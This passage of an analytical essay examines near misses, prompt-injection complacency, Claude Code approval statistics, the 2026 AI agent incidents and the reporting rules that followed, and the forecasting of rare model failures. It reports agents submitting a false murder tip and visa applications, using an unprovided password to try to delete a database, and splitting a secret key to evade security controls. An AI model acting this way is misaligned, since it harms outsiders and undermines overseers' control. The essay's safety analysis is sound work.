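NASA is a single organization with unusual pressures, but experiments suggest that the same mistake is common. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. Only luck separated the near miss from the failure, so participants apparently judged the decisions mainly by their outcomes.

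In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley showed participants data on past failures and gave one group an additional paragraph about near misses. That group perceived less risk and was more likely to choose the riskier option. Participants felt safer without necessarily changing their estimate of the odds, so learning from a good record doesn't fully explain the effect.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with written scenarios that included hurricanes and oil rigs threatened by storms. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger the next time and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held for people with different levels of experience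 with the hazards. But people may be more careful with their own homes than they were in these scenarios.

The first interpretation seems to be the usual one. *Interpreting Near Misses*, an AIHA column on this research, says that most people see near misses as being like false alarms, and that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely seeing them as warnings before anything bad has happened.

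The wording of an incident report could affect whether a near miss leads to a fix. When the bicycle wholesaler's mail server bounces the email containing 4,000 customers' bank details, the office could accurately report either that no data left the company or that the data stayed only because the attachment was too big. The experiments suggest that readers of the second report would be more likely to fix the agent. But if the office described every trivial slip this way, people would probably stop taking the reports seriously.

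### Agents that have got away with it so far

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to AI agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on the blog Embrace The Red. One of his main concerns is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them. Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let agents take consequential actions based on such untrusted material. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, he says, the companies mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security and lower their guard or drop human oversight.

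Willison (2025), commenting on *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused real economic harm that made headlines. Most of the larger agent incidents of 2026 described earlier involved no outside attacker, so they don't resolve that question.

NASA's engineers had burned O-rings they could measure, whereas a company whose agent nobody has attacked has nothing to examine. Rehberger is therefore partly describing complacency after a quiet period, which is closer to the worry about rarer failures than Vaughan's Challenger case is. A quiet period is also weaker evidence of safety when there may be an attacker, because the attacker can wait until the agent has access to something worth stealing.

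Some of the trust may have been earned. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models running with Anthropic's automatic safety check. But the attacks were designed against an older model, and an attacker who studied the current defences might do better.

### What users do with permission prompts

Until recently, Claude Code asked most users to approve each potentially risky action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports 93%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have been proposing more sensible commands.

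A 97% approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every request and stops every dangerous command would still approve almost all requests. To judge whether users are careless, we need to know how often they approve dangerous commands.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

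The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also making the case for auto mode, which replaces most approvals with a check by another AI model. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if real users caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half of them.

The decline from 17% to 5% is consistent with each harmless request making the next one seem safer. Tiredness or habit could also produce it, and people often miss rare targets, as a later section on planted X-ray images explains. NASA's engineers looked carefully at the damage and decided it was acceptable, but a tester may not have read the fiftieth request before approving it. A better explanation of the danger might help people who have examined a risk and accepted it, but do nothing for people who approve requests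 without reading them. Asking those people less often would be more useful.

Users do pay attention to some requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But a plan gives them something substantial to disagree with, and they may reject it for reasons unrelated to safety. Nearly half of active command-line users have also written rules that let some shell commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

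### Checking less often, intervening more

Some of this has a more favourable explanation. According to a Blockchain News report on an Anthropic study of February 2026, new users of Claude Code ran about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for new users.

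Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes these users as stepping in when something seems unusual. They may have learned that approving every file search wastes attention, and that they can supervise better by watching the work as a whole. The study it covers, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that part of the increase may come from users adjusting the default settings to their preferences as they get to know the product.

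The interruption figures only partly support this reading. New users who approve each action have less need to interrupt, because the agent already waits for their approval. Switching from approvals to interruptions would raise the interruption rate even if total oversight fell. Experienced users could also interrupt more often per turn but less often per action if their turns are longer. For example, if a new user's turn has ten actions and an experienced user's has 30, the new user interrupts once every 200 actions and the experienced user once every 333.

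The figures also don't show why people interrupted. Stopping the agent because it chose the wrong font counts the same as stopping it from deleting a database. To test the favourable explanation, Anthropic could repeat its experiment with experienced users supervising as they usually do, and see how many stop the dangerous command in time.

### When the anomalies become rare

Harmless anomalies are useful as warnings only if people treat them as warnings. By the end of 1985, another burned O-ring was unlikely to change NASA's mind, so the agency would have lost little if fewer had burned. A burned ring might even have been harder to dismiss if it had been the first in two years, since repetition helped make the damage seem normal.

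In the earlier model, though, extra attention can offset only a limited fall in the number of failures. The tester results give a very rough idea of that limit. If people act on 5% of relevant small failures when these are common and 17% when they are rare, as the testers did with dangerous commands, they are 3.4 times as likely to act on each failure when failures are rare. That offsets a threefold fall in the number of failures but not a hundredfold one. Permission requests aren't failures, so the real factor could be quite different.

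Quiet periods also cause complacency. After Challenger, NASA redesigned parts of the shuttle, changed its procedures and hired more safety staff. According to Vaughan, the growing number of successful missions then revived the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle and helped justify cutting the safety staff again. This suggests that a good record can lead an organization to weaken the safety measures that produced it. However, budget pressure also contributed to the cuts, and the period wasn't free of warnings, since foam kept striking the shuttle throughout.

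An organization can protect itself by deciding in advance what should never happen and judging each anomaly against that expectation, instead of against the last anomaly it accepted. It can't stop work for every fault, because a system like the shuttle has many. But erosion of 0.171 inches, when the predicted maximum was 0.090, meant the analysis was wrong, whether or not the shuttle landed safely. The wholesaler could decide before using its agent that the agent should never email bank details to anyone. The first attempt would then be a reason to stop and investigate, even if the email bounced. Someone other than the manager who wants the work finished should decide when it can resume. At NASA, Mulloy had the authority to waive his own constraint.

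Automatic checks can hide near misses from users, which makes such rules more important. When Claude Code's check blocks a command, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue by itself. Anthropic says the check has prevented Claude from publishing an internal report on a public website and from shutting down hundreds of processors that were training models. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included at least one blocked action. Many of the blocked actions were probably harmless, but someone who regularly reviewed a sample would find near misses that users may never have noticed.

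## The government response to the 2026 agent incidents

NASA kept flying the space shuttle despite years of burned O-rings, but grounded it for more than two and a half years after the loss of Challenger. Political scientists call such a disaster a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), defines it as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time, so an industry has little time to settle on its own explanation before its critics hear the news. A warning shot can be a focusing event because revealing a danger is enough to meet the definition's harm condition.

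In Birkland's account, attention is only the first step towards a new policy. The event moves a problem up the agenda, and groups that want change use it to argue that existing policy has failed. Legislators then have little time to choose among the available proposals before attention fades, so a group that prepared its proposal earlier has a large advantage. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months of the accident.

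Many disasters lead to no such law. Birkland found that hurricanes changed policy less than earthquakes did, partly because scientists and engineers had organised to press for earthquake safety and no comparable group existed for hurricanes. After a hurricane, attention went mostly to relief and then faded. Organised groups can also block one another, as happened with nuclear power.

The political scientist John Kingdon pointed out that officials learn about problems from indicators, such as the yearly number of road deaths, as well as from disasters. These indicators can keep pressure on officials when nothing dramatic has happened.

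Together, these ideas imply that as agents' visible failures become rarer, the indicators will look better, so steady pressure for rules should weaken. But each failure that does occur should get more attention, like the first misdirected email in a year at the wholesaler's office. Whether a few closely watched failures achieve as much as constant pressure depends on whether someone has a workable proposal ready when they happen.

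### From July to December 2026

US agencies were working on agent incidents before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 1 May, the cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and partners in five countries published guidance on adopting agents carefully. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people met on 14 May to discuss how to manage AI incidents, including harm from unintended actions. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term President Trump later ordered federal agencies to use for AI.

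State officials were among those who wanted binding rules after the summer's incidents. ITWeb reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined more than 20 others in calling on Congress to regulate large AI models urgently. The appeal had no legal force, but Bonta also subpoenaed OpenAI, and California later sued the company.

The White House preferred an agreement, and on 29 September six companies signed an accord with Trump that included independent checks of their most powerful models, according to the Ukrainian news site inshe.tv. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October, he created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate policy and recommend how to oversee the technology.

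| Date in 2026 | Measure | Whether it binds companies |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | No |
| 9 October | The Super Intelligence Force tells companies to report incidents immediately | The force says so, but it named no penalty |
| 14 October | The EU's AI Office begins its first checks under the AI Act | Yes, under a law that predates the incidents |
| 16 October | Incident guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA | No |
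| 11 November | A general US rule on reporting cyber incidents is still under White House review | Not yet |

Inshe.tv also reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. One proposal in Congress would have developers show their models to a new safety board 45 days before release. Anthropic proposed a bill that would let a court stop a model that threatened to cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Such a bill might prevent a catastrophe, but its threshold is far above any harm agents caused in 2026.

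### A false murder tip and 20 visa applications

The statement of 9 October followed two incidents at Anthropic. In one, the company was having its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

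On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It filled in the form as a possible witness and claimed to recall someone near the scene who matched the description. The website's filter marked the tip as spam, so investigators never received it. This was a near miss, since a believable false tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

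In the other incident, an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and found no breach of its systems. If these applications and the police tip had the same cause, the May application was an early warning, and acting on it could have prevented the rest. But Anthropic did not discover any of the applications until late September.

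The police criticised Anthropic for the 81-day delay, most of which passed before anyone at the company knew what had happened. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later.

Anthropic told the Super Intelligence Force about the incidents on 9 October. The same day, the force announced that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this "not optional", but as Curi and colleagues point out, it did not explain how it would enforce the duty or punish a company that ignored it. The statement cited the president's memorandum of understanding with the companies, but no law requiring such reports.

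Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the statement as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. Yet according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, the task force was still considering mandatory reporting when Clayton spoke about the statement on 17 October. The "order" is therefore best understood as a demand backed by political pressure. Companies may well obey, since they have good reasons to stay on good terms with the government, but it would be hard to take one to court for reporting late.

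The guidance published on 16 October is more precise and explicitly voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as a significant uninstructed action that compromises the limits an operator has set on an agent's task, or the operator's measures for keeping humans in control. The incident need not affect anyone outside the company. Making an unauthorised payment or contacting an outsider without permission may qualify, even if the agent hacks nothing.

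It isn't certain that the murder tip meets the definition, because Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on random websites and its list of prohibitions didn't mention forms. But the definition includes implicit limits, and no reasonable reader would take "perform an example task" as permission to invent a witness. The guidance also advises companies to state an agent's limits clearly and to expect agents to find gaps in the companies' security.

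### How well the two predictions did

Visible failures didn't decline in 2026, so the year's events can't show whether steady pressure weakens when they do. Curi and colleagues report that in the several weeks before the October statement, companies had been publishing more accounts of misbehaving models, and that Washington felt pressure to act as incidents accumulated. This suggests that a steady supply of incidents matters, and that officials might do less without one.

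The prediction that rarer events get more attention looks weaker. Little like the attack on Hugging Face had happened before, so if rarity were decisive, that attack should have produced the strongest federal demand. The visa applications came after months of other incidents and did almost no harm, yet they and the murder tip led the White House to say reporting was no longer optional.

One possible explanation is that the government was now the victim. Birkland's definition includes harm to a particular group, and here that group included the officials who could respond. It was also easy to understand why a machine shouldn't send false evidence to the police. A second explanation is that patience had run out, and almost any new incident would have had the same effect. In that case, the same visa applications might have seemed like a curiosity after a quiet year. The available evidence doesn't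 distinguish between the two explanations.

Agent incidents also fail one of Birkland's conditions, because the public and officials often learn of them long after the company does. Anthropic published its report 11 days after discovering the murder tip, and described the real-world effects of this and other incidents as minimal. The delay gave the company time to prepare an explanation, though this doesn't seem to have helped much with the police or the White House. A less forthcoming company could have waited longer, and the authorities might never have identified the sender of a tip that landed in a spam folder.

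Birkland's point about prepared proposals fits the record better. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October guidance was a step towards carrying out a recommendation in the White House's 2025 AI plan. Officials had held a large workshop five months earlier, and outside experts had commented on the practices. Officials therefore had guidance ready to publish a week after the visa incident became public, but it was voluntary.

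A binding rule takes much longer. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in March 2022, ten months after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the eastern United States. The law generally requires critical infrastructure organisations to report a substantial incident within 72 hours, but only once CISA has completed the detailed rule. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* reports that CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and that the White House was still reviewing it on 11 November. The duty was therefore not yet in force more than four years after Congress passed the law.

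The EU could act faster because it already had a law. Interfax-Ukraine reports that a European Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI about agents that had taken over a German website. He said the Commission had gained enforcement powers in early August. Interfax-Ukraine attributes these powers to the Digital Services Act, but it probably means the AI Act, which matches the date. The Commission did not need a new incident to gain these powers, though the incidents gave it a reason to use them.

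### The case against binding rules

Trump rejects what he calls "overly burdensome regulation" and wants companies to deploy secure AI quickly. Clayton is more willing to impose duties, but he too says the government should stay informed without holding developers back. They worry that a rushed rule would slow useful work and perhaps address only the most recent incident.

Cost is a more specific objection. Eurasia Review acknowledges that protected logs, independent tests and careful reports require staff and equipment that a small laboratory may not have. It suggests common templates, shared testing facilities and narrow disclosure rules. Many companies asked CISA for lighter duties, clearer definitions and less overlap with other rules in response to the long-delayed US cyber rule, which shows that they take such costs seriously.

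Publishing a full account of how an agent escaped from a test could give attackers instructions. Eurasia Review therefore proposes giving regulators and victims confidential technical reports and the public a summary.

Anthropic was publicly reprimanded after it found and disclosed its own incidents. Companies may respond by reporting sooner, but they may also search old records less thoroughly. Workers at Texas City left injuries unreported because they feared the consequences. A regulator could reduce this risk by punishing concealment and slow repair more severely than the incident itself, but it would need to know what the company had concealed.

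These are good reasons to design a reporting rule carefully, but they don't show that voluntary reporting is enough. The companies with the most embarrassing near misses have the most to lose by sharing them. In December, a security executive argued in TechRadar that the October guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Under the guidance, companies should notify people whose systems their agents have compromised, but this is voluntary, so victims can't rely on it.

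### Which small failures reach a regulator

The October guidance, California's SB 53 (a 2025 law on advanced AI models) and two sets of duties in the EU AI Act treat small failures very differently. Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, and a code of practice details the duties for companies that sign it.

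| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| October guidance (voluntary) | A significant uninstructed action that breaches the operator's limits | Public details "as early as feasible"; existing legal deadlines still apply | Companies share them if they choose |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (binding once the high-risk duties apply) | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days in general, ten for a death, two for critical infrastructure | Not covered |
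| EU AI Act, Article 55 (binding) | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; two to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | The code covers them only as background to a serious incident |
| California's SB 53 (binding) | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm, but also some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Not covered, apart from some deception |

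Article 73 will take effect later than its drafters planned, because the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) had expected the Article 73 guidelines to take effect in August 2026.

The binding rules mostly require reports only after serious harm. In the earlier model, regulators would then receive reports of severe failures but almost none of the p/q everyday failures that come first. If those everyday failures became a hundred times rarer, official records would barely change. Regulators would lose warnings only from other sources, such as news reports, complaints and companies' voluntary disclosures. So for a regulator that relies on mandatory reports, the reporting threshold is a bigger obstacle to getting early warnings than the growing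 reliability of agents.

Under one exception in SB 53, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That is close to the warning Carlsmith most wanted, but a developer can easily conclude that an incident doesn't meet the standard.

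Two examples reported by ITWeb show how much depends on that judgement. In the first, OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents had uploaded users' images to outside platforms. The uploads matter to the users, but SB 53 would probably not cover them because they involve no death, injury or catastrophic risk. In the second, an agent trying to obtain another team's work split a secret access key into pieces to evade security controls and published it. This looks more like deception of the developer, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that one leaked key did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

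Deadlines have a weakness too, because in all three laws they depend on when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic told the police about the murder tip nine days after discovering it, which would have met a 15-day limit, but that limit would not have shortened the 72 days before the discovery. A rule could instead require companies to search a sample of their agents' records every week and report what the search covered. The October guidance comes closer to this, since it recommends monitoring agents' actions and reasoning and testing whether the monitors work.

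The guidance also recommends a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Fernández Ashman and colleagues had criticised the EU's draft guidelines for lacking one, and for treating an incident as a single failure by a single system. Both gaps would have mattered in the attack on Hugging Face, since hundreds of agents took part and the victim was the first to notice.

The guidance could hide useful warnings because it counts an action that results from prompt injection as instructed, and so not primarily a control incident. This helps investigators separate an agent's own choices from an attacker's. But an agent with permission to delete every file is dangerous whether it acts on its own or on an attacker's instructions, and a company that keeps the two kinds of report apart may overlook that the same permission contributed to both.

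### An agent stopped just before it deletes a database

Suppose the bicycle wholesaler asks its agent to clear out old test files. The agent finds a password that nobody gave it for this job, connects to the live customer database and enters a command to delete everything. The hosting company's software holds the command for confirmation, and a clerk cancels it a minute before it would run.

Under the October guidance, this might be a near miss or a control incident. Using the password may itself be a significant uninstructed action that breached a limit, even though no data was lost. If the agent had only the access it was supposed to have and the confirmation step stopped it, it is better described as a near miss. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. In either case, neither the wholesaler nor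 the model's developer has to tell anyone.

Article 73 wouldn't apply, because an agent that tidies files for a bicycle wholesaler is not a high-risk system. The same agent could be high-risk if it managed a power station's records, but the cancelled command would still have caused none of the listed harms. Article 55 applies to the developer of the underlying model, and its reporting duty also covers only serious incidents. If a similar agent later did serious damage, a developer following the code might have to include this near miss in its report, provided the wholesaler had told the developer about it.

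SB 53 wouldn't require a report either, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive the developer. Even a lie to the clerk about what the command did wouldn't have required one, because the relevant exception covers deceiving the company that developed the model, not a customer.

Now suppose the clerk had been at lunch and the agent had deleted the database. This would be a severe failure for the wholesaler and probably a control incident under the guidance, but it would still fall outside Article 73 and probably not meet SB 53's thresholds. Article 55 might apply if the lost data amounted to serious harm to property. The PocketOS deletion, which left people waiting for cars that businesses had no record of renting out, raises the same difficulty. Agents could destroy data at many small companies before any of these laws clearly required anyone to tell a regulator.

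Making every near miss reportable would give a regulator too many reports, most of them about harmless commands. If agents carry out 100 million tasks a year and software blocks a risky action in one task in 1,000, the regulator would receive about 270 reports a day. It makes more sense to require reports only for near misses that could have caused serious harm. That would include a cancelled command to delete 4,000 customer records but not a blocked attempt to rename a folder.

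Those reports would also need to include the same kinds of facts so that incidents can be compared. Eurasia Review proposes a short record of the agent's assignment and tools, the limit it crossed, how people detected and contained it, any effect on outsiders, and the conditions for resuming work. The record would separate what the agent did from theories about what it intended, which are as hard to settle in these incidents as in the shutdown experiments.

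### Whether warnings change policy at all

Some people expect even dramatic warnings to achieve little. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares points out that governments did not ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous or more transmissible, after the COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people. He argues that such a ban should be much easier than restraining AI, because the research has few supporters and little money behind it. Since governments didn't impose the ban even after the pandemic, he sees little reason to expect them to restrain AI after a similar warning.

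The comparison is fair, but it has two weaknesses. First, people still disagree about whether research had anything to do with the pandemic, whereas nobody disputes whose agents attacked Hugging Face. Second, governments sometimes respond late. Trump restricted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. By then, people who blamed a laboratory had influence in the White House and a policy they wanted, which would explain the restriction under Birkland's theory. A response that late would help little if AI developed quickly in the meantime.

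Competition is another reason for pessimism. Suppose two AI companies can each race or pause. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If both make the same choice, each gets 50 on average. Each company that races adds d to the chance of a disaster in which both lose 200. Whatever the other company does, racing gains a company 50 and adds 200 × d to its expected loss, so it races whenever d is below 25%.

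Before any warning, both companies think d is 2%, so the net gain from racing is 50 − 4 = 46. A warning shot raises their estimate to 10%, which lowers the net gain to 50 − 20 = 30. Because this is still positive, both continue to race, even though they have understood the warning and taken it into account. Each company's expected payoff falls from 42 to 10. Both would prefer a mutual pause, worth 50 each, but neither gains by pausing alone.

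A warning can even speed up the race, because agents that break into a well-defended company also show how capable they are. If that persuades both racing companies that the winner will get 150, the gain from racing rises to 75 before accounting for risk. Subtracting 20 for the added risk leaves 55, so racing is more attractive than it was before the warning.

But the game also shows how a warning could make a rule work. Suppose a government imposes a penalty of 40 on any company that races, and the prize is still 100. Before the warning, the net gain from racing is 46 − 40 = 6, so both companies race and pay the penalty. After the warning, the net gain is 30 − 40 = −10, so both pause. Neither the warning nor the penalty would be enough alone. A voluntary accord adds no penalty, unless a company that breaks it loses customers or political favour.

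The record of 2026 gives the pessimists considerable support. Within five months of the Hugging Face attack, the main new federal measures in the United States were a voluntary accord, voluntary guidance and a demand with no stated penalty. OpenAI resumed training after pauses of days or weeks. But these incidents killed nobody, so they are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a larger disaster.

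Even in 2026, warnings had some effect. Within weeks, the administration went from praising self-regulation to insisting that incident reports were not optional. European officials began checks, and American companies faced lawsuits and subpoenas. Five months is also a short time to pass a law, since the Oil Pollution Act took 17 months even with years of preparation.

The Super Intelligence Force will have to decide whether to propose making its demand a binding rule. It started work in mid-October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), and its recommendations are due in early 2027. If it recommends mandatory reports of near misses that could have caused serious harm, regulators will have that proposal ready when the next incident happens, even if Congress doesn't act on it at first.

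## Anthropic's method for forecasting rare failures from small tests

A duty to report near misses does little good before any have happened. A developer could instead try to estimate the chance of a severe failure from tests. The obvious way is to run the agent many times and count the severe failures, but the count will usually be zero, which doesn't rule out a rare failure.

If each run independently has a chance q of a severe failure, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. This equals 5% when q is about 3/n, so n clean runs give a 95% upper limit on q of about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100,000 clean runs, q could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which would mean 300 severe failures in 10 million tasks. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need three million clean runs, and would have to repeat them for each new model.

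Counting failures also discards information. A run in which the agent had a 10% chance of deleting a database but didn't delete it counts the same as a run in which the chance was one in a trillion.

### Measuring chances instead of counting failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-step method that uses this information to predict how a model will respond to tens of thousands of queries from tests on a few hundred.

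1. Choose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. For each test query, measure h, the chance that the model's reply shows the behaviour. The researchers can estimate h by drawing many replies to the same query. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, they can calculate h from the probabilities the model gives to each word.
3. Convert each h to a score, ψ = −log(−log h), using natural logarithms. A higher chance gives a higher score.
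4. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Fit the straight line log S(ψ) = aψ + b to the ten highest scores, where a is the slope and b the intercept.
5. Extend the line. If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a. Reversing step 3 turns this score back into a chance.

The method uses only the highest scores because a few queries often account for most of the risk. One query with a 50% chance of a harmful reply adds as many expected failures as 50,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance.

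The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values tends towards one of three distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, log S is close to a straight line in the upper tail. Jones and colleagues expected a Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with the way a language model's errors shrink as its training grows. This reasoning supports trying a straight line but doesn't guarantee that a given model's scores will follow one.

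Suppose the bicycle wholesaler tests its agent on 1,000 customer emails and measures, for each one, the chance that the reply reveals another customer's bank details. The ten highest chances lie on a line between the first two rows of this table.

| Share of emails | Chance of a leak is at least | Score ψ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 | Test |
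| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 3 | −0.14 | Forecast |

The line has a slope of −3.32 and an intercept of −11.98. For 100,000 emails, log n is 11.51, so Q(n) = −(11.51 − 11.98)/(−3.32) = −0.14, which corresponds to a chance of about 32%.

If the agent had answered each test email once, the test would have had a 98% chance of showing no leak. The rule of three would then have given an upper limit of 300 leaks in 100,000 emails. The line predicts about six, which is a much more useful estimate if the line holds at that scale. Roughly four fifths of those leaks would come from the riskiest one email in 1,000.

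### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested whether models would give harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries per substance. They based their forecasts on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results on 10,000 to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of any harmful output.

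They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many system prompts. The baseline method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest. Most of the errors below were averaged on a logarithmic scale and then converted to factors.

| Forecast | Error of the new method | Error of the baseline |
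|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of a specific harmful output | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries with a high chance of a harmful keyword | Factor of 6 | Factor of about 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful output | Factor of about 20 | Factor of about 330 |
| Highest chance of choosing a misaligned action | 5 percentage points | 12 percentage points |

The new method clearly beats the baseline, but a factor of 50 is still a large error. The forecasts in the first row varied widely in accuracy, with 72% falling within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the highest chance 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

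Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, highlights the result for misaligned actions. But a developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt tested has made the model favour the misaligned answer. In those cases, the errors were 14 and 18 percentage points, so the advantage was much smaller. Choosing an answer to a question about shutdown is also quite different from disabling a shutdown script.

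### Tests and extensions since 2025

In the most direct later test, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a test on 250 prompts underestimated the highest chance among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60.

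One difficulty is that small samples can give a misleading picture of the tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured how quickly extreme toxicity scores become rarer. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change the shape of the tail considerably, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 30 times smaller. The smaller sample had passed a standard check of the fit, so passing that check doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate. After correcting for the upper limit on the scores, Zhou found tails close to the Gumbel type that Jones and colleagues assume. However, Zhou measured how toxic replies were, not the probability of getting a given reply.

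Measuring a chance of one in 10,000 takes many replies, but other researchers have reduced the number needed for the second step. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes altering the model's internal activity to make harmful replies common, then correcting for the change. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful reply 20% of the time, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those replies. The original model's chance of a harmful reply is then 20%/2,000, or one in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain counting.

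Angell and colleagues also confirmed that small chances of harm matter when a model is asked many times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Wording also made a large difference. For one request, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised another model's chance of a harmful reply from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A test could therefore cover the right topics and still be badly misleading because of how its requests are worded.

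Importance sampling can fail if the altered model rarely misbehaves in some of the ways the original could. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the few such cases that appear need enormous corrections, which can make the estimate useless. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead splits a tiny chance into a product of larger ones. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the stage before. The method requires a score that rises as the model gets closer to the failure, so it would help little with a severe failure that has no milder version.

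*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to grade estimates of probabilities as small as one in a billion. The method can penalize underestimates more than overestimates, which suits safety work, where the two mistakes have very different consequences.

### Agents that act over many steps

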